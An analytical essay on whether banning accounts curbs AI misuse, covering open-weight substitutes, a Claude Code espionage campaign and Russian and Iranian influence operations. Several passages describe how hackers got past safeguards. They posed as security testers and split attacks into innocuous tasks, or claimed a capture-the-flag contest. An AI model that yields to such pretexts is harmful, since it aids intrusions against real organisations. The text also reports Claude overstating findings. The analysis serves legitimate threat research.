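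Some analysts think that losing access to a company's models would do very little to hinder routine hacking. An article in Lawfare discusses an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague, low-skill instructions and let them find the weaknesses and write the attack code. The article argues that Qwen 3.6, which can run on a local machine and has guardrails that are easy to remove, would now do the job. This is an informed judgment that nobody has tested by rerunning the attack with Qwen. The NCSC's findings are consistent with this view. It saw attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of this, whichever model the attackers used.

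OpenAI used a marginal-risk argument for its own open-weight release in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the company's gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model performed worse than OpenAI's hosted o3 and did not go far beyond the open-weight models already available. But every release raises the baseline for the next comparison, so a developer can truthfully call each step small while the substitutes available to a banned user become much better.

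Anthropic also says that banned companies can copy hosted models to improve the alternatives that banned users switch to. In its research, a model distilled from a frontier model gained dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to copying. But if its finding is right, banning accounts that copy Claude could do more to counter switching than banning individual hackers, because the alternatives would stay weaker for longer.

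The main reply to the critics is that attackers go to considerable trouble to get hosted models, which suggests they think the alternatives are worse. In September 2026, Google reported that attackers were stealing access to paid AI services (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracked attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

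Theft is imperfect evidence that a model is better than open-weight alternatives, though, because a stolen key also provides free computing power and hides the thief behind a real customer. The hunt for an unreleased model is stronger evidence, because the criminal already had stolen keys for existing ones.

Based on test scores, the advantage of hosted models appears to be real but shrinking. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. Anyone has been able to download the model since November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3 it led all open-weight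 models on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

The best open-weight models now trail the strongest public hosted ones by some months. A ban may therefore keep a hacking group from using the newest abilities for a while, but the group can soon download a model about as good as the one it lost. The gap could matter more in practice than on a test, since a long intrusion requires a model to avoid mistakes over many steps. It probably matters least for propaganda, where Llama 3 was good enough for CopyCop.

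### A worked example

A simple formula shows how return and substitution affect the value of a ban:

reduction in misuse = d × (1 − m × q)

Here d is the share of misuse that the provider catches, m is the share of caught users who continue anyway, and q is how useful their replacement is compared with the model they lost. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the provider catches half of all misuse (d = 0.5) and 90% of the users it bans carry on (m = 0.9). If their substitute is 90% as useful as the original model (q = 0.9), bans reduce misuse by 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 9.5%. If the substitute is half as useful (q = 0.5), the reduction is 27.5%. If the users who carry on all return to the same model, q is 1 and the reduction is 5%.

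With these numbers, making it harder for banned users to continue helps exactly as much as keeping the substitutes worse. If q stays at 0.9 but only half of the banned users continue, the reduction is again 27.5%. Identity checks and action against resellers could therefore make bans more effective even if open-weight models keep improving, provided that the users they stop do not download one of those models instead.

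The real values are unknown, and q depends on the task. It may be close to 1 for translating a phishing email and much lower for running an intrusion from start to finish. The formula also leaves out the time an operator loses while switching and the intelligence a provider gains from the account.

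## The case that the threat is overstated

Even a ban that stops a user completely prevents little harm if the user was achieving little. Critics of the AI companies' reports think this is often true. Their argument has become weaker for hacking since 2025, but it still fits most of the influence operation cases the companies publish.

### The Claude Code espionage campaign

The dispute over hacking became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts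 as it found them. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The hackers had built a program that split each attack into small jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. A person entered the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. A person reviewed the results before approving the break-in. Once inside, Claude tried stolen passwords on other systems, searched databases and sorted the contents by their intelligence value. A person made the final decision about what to steal. To get past Claude's safeguards, the hackers claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses, and each job looked legitimate on its own.

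Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. But the estimate covers work done during the attacks and seems to leave out building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human labor, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

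Klein also estimated that the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This estimate is more useful than the percentage for judging a ban because it compares the work with and without the model. If it is roughly right, losing Claude would set this group back much more than losing a translator would. However, the group would keep its framework and could try to connect another model to it.

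The campaign's results were modest. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its output. Press coverage made the campaign sound more successful than Anthropic had claimed. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had breached at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic had counted about 30 targets.

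Even so, a few intrusions can be valuable to a spy agency. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers had given other teams their access to victims' networks for longer operations. Closing the Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the networks.

### What the security researchers objected to

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and that the techniques it described were all standard ones that defenders could already detect. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without those indicators, other organizations could not check whether the same hackers had attacked them too.

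Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This did not help anyone else. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases. This objection concerns how useful the report was to defenders, and a badly described attack can still be serious.

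Beaumont's point about novelty is more relevant to the size of the threat. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," he wrote, as quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Anthropic largely agreed, finding that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers use, and wrote code mostly to connect those tools to Claude. The disagreement is over whether it matters that a few people can now carry out familiar attacks quickly and against many targets at once.

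Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Klein's figure of ten people partly answers this question of uplift, but it is an expert's guess rather than a measurement.

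Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that Claude would have cooperated so much with the hackers. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate cyberattacks* quotes him asking why models would give these attackers what they want 90% of the time. But Anthropic's 90% figure was the share of the work that Claude did, and Anthropic did not report how many requests Claude refused.

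Independent evidence also indicates that simple pretexts work. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini declined, but it gave useful help after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag hacking competition. The hacker later used the same story to get help with phishing and attack code.

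Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could run a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be caught, to show Washington what they could do. That is possible, but other state-linked groups, including the Russian group GTG-20006, have since used Claude for real espionage, and it seems unlikely that they all wanted to be caught. A simpler explanation is that the hackers thought Claude was the best tool available and accepted the risk.

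### Publicity and regulation

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Other critics suspected that Anthropic's report was marketing, since reporting that a model is dangerous also advertises its capabilities.

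Anthropic does have something to gain. It competes with free models, and it ends its report by urging security teams to use AI for defense, which it sells. But it calls for better safeguards, better detection and more information sharing in the report, not for restrictions on open models. It also makes two unflattering admissions, that Claude invented results and that hackers talked it into attacking real organizations. LeCun had an interest too, since his employer released the Llama models.

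A company's motives are a good reason to ask for outside confirmation of its findings, but they do not show that the findings are false. Confirmation like Microsoft's separate evidence on the Russian attacks through hotel networks would have answered many critics in 2025.

### How hackers' use of AI has changed

Google's reports cover almost two years, long enough to check the skeptics' claims against later events. In January 2025, Google found that attackers were using Gemini to be more productive but were not gaining new abilities.

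By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found five pieces of malware with new AI features. Attackers had used three of them in real operations, including an APT28 tool that got its commands from Qwen. The other two were experiments. One, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code so antivirus software would not recognize it. Its author had left that function switched off, and the malware could not yet compromise a device.

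Using a model also hurt some attackers. An Iranian state-sponsored group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt more of the group's campaign. Skeptics could reasonably conclude at the time that AI gave state hackers modest help and sometimes exposed their operations.

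Google's findings in May 2026 were more serious. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test code for exploiting them. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that APT45's resulting collection of attack code would be impractical to manage without AI. This is a direct claim that AI made the group more capable, although Google did not measure the effect. A suspected Chinese group also used two agentic hacking tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

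Criminals used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The attack bypassed the second step of a login, but it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity* reports that in September 2026, Google described a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass password theft campaign in under six hours. The AI agent scanned for weaknesses, fixed problems as they arose and changed its network addresses without constant human direction. But Google had not yet seen AI exploit a previously unknown flaw in a live target entirely by itself, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

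On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". State-linked groups and criminals were both adopting frameworks in which several AI agents work together, and one had autonomously turned software flaws into working attacks on real targets, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026).

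These findings make one of the main skeptical claims of 2025 out of date. Researchers who doubted Anthropic's account argued that AI agents could not carry out tasks with many steps without human help, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old tools. The first part is no longer true, and the second is hard to defend when one criminal can build and run a large campaign in an afternoon.

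Beaumont's point about familiar techniques has held up better, because the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November 2026 still exploited familiar weaknesses. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, apparently made a similar argument in 2025. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) cites him as thinking that most organizations mainly need to improve their basic defenses.

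But many organizations lack good basic defenses, and an attacker who needs hours instead of weeks can reach more of them before they fix a known flaw. The harm is therefore not small just because the techniques are familiar, though their familiarity does make it easier for attackers to get by with a weaker model after a ban.

### Propaganda that few people see

To succeed, an influence operation has to reach people and persuade some of them, and their changed opinions have to affect something, such as a vote or a law. Reach is the easiest of these to observe, and most operations in AI companies' reports fail at that step.

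The two China-linked campaigns that OpenAI reported in June 2026 are typical. One blamed data centers for rising electricity prices, and OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful breakout and no sign that it had shifted public opinion. Accounts linked to the other campaign posted the false claim about leaked ChatGPT data. OpenAI found no evidence that the claim had spread beyond X or that any real account with a large following had repeated it.

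When OpenAI first reported on influence operations in May 2024, the company's Ben Nimmo said that AI helps propagandists write more and translate better, but that they still struggle to put the material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a similar conclusion two years later. Operators from several countries had used Gemini to research, write and translate, but the group had not found the resulting material in circulation and saw no "breakthrough capabilities".

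The June campaigns had so few readers that OpenAI justified the bans mainly by what they revealed. OpenAI acknowledged that the public debate over data centers was legitimate and that the operators were exploiting concerns people already had. Its report that the campaign went nowhere is fairly credible, because the company benefits if opposition to data centers looks foreign and this finding runs against that interest. Its claim that the campaign was still significant is easier to doubt because it serves that interest.

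Sometimes the model is only a small part of the operation. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around a fake Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute. The institute's website carried copied research under the wrong authors' names, and some of its text appeared to be machine-translated from a Slavic language. OpenAI's models had not written the site's content. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts promoting the site, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Banning the accounts removed one source of promotion but did not take down the website.

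### Operation Dark Clark

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on October 8, 2026, describes the best counterexample to the claim that these operations reach nobody. Russian operators ran the operation, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. OpenAI's investigators named it Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", an invented person who supposedly led a research organization in the region. It was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category Five of the Breakout Scale.

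The rating rests largely on a chain of events that began in Peru. The operators claimed they had impersonated an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering Poland, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

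Other fakes also drew official attention. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Ecuador, they spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

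The stories reached the public and drew political reactions, but neither the politician's proposal nor the government's denial shows how many people believed them. The Polish politician may have already held the same view of Bandera, and a proposal to ban people may never become a ban. Officials may also deny a rumor because they fear it will spread, before it has persuaded many people. Dark Clark therefore shows that these operations can reach the public, but it is weak evidence that they change many minds.

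Dark Clark is even weaker evidence that ChatGPT made the difference. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. They also used it to translate, edit, and produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio clips, but OpenAI found that generating fakes was a minority of the work. Their front organization, the Social Research Center, published more than 60 articles. People in Latin America wrote much of this material, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Dark Clark and an Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

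The ban took away an AI tool for translation and editing and a convenient way to write status reports, but the center kept its staff and budget, and its operators could still send a fake email to a school.

OpenAI probably gained more from the status reports than the operators lost from the ban. The reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians controlled the center rather than just observing it. Publishing this could damage the center, because a front organization depends on people not knowing who runs it. Researchers who learn who pays them can quit, and editors can turn down the center's next article.

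But the reports are unreliable about results. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes operators who exaggerated their successes and took credit for events they had not caused. They also took credit for a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously linked that story to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence network. OpenAI could not tell whether the operators belonged to Politology or were claiming its work as their own.

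Operators who exaggerate to their superiors can also cite an AI company's report to support their claims. A public Category Five rating, the highest that OpenAI has given, would look impressive in a request for more money. OpenAI still had good reason to publish, since schools, newspapers and the center's own staff needed the warning. But because exposure can help operators in this way, companies should carefully separate what an operation achieved from what its members claimed.

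OpenAI gave the Iranian operation, which it called "Bogus Bylines", a lower rating for reach, Category Four, but the operation may have depended more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names across about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The articles often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI could not identify who was behind the operation, but thought it looked like the work of a commercial firm working for hire.

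Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, which helped get them caught. He thought AI was more valuable to the Iranians, because it helped them write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. An Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years earlier, he said.

If Linvill is right, the ban set back the Iranian operation more than it did Dark Clark, even though Dark Clark had the wider reach. A Breakout Scale rating is therefore a poor guide to how much a ban matters. Weak checks by publishers also contributed to the operators' success. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without staff review. The Middle East Monitor, a British site that had run at least 21 of the operation's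 articles, took down the fake authors' pages, but the Daily Kos posts were still online when NPR reported the ban.
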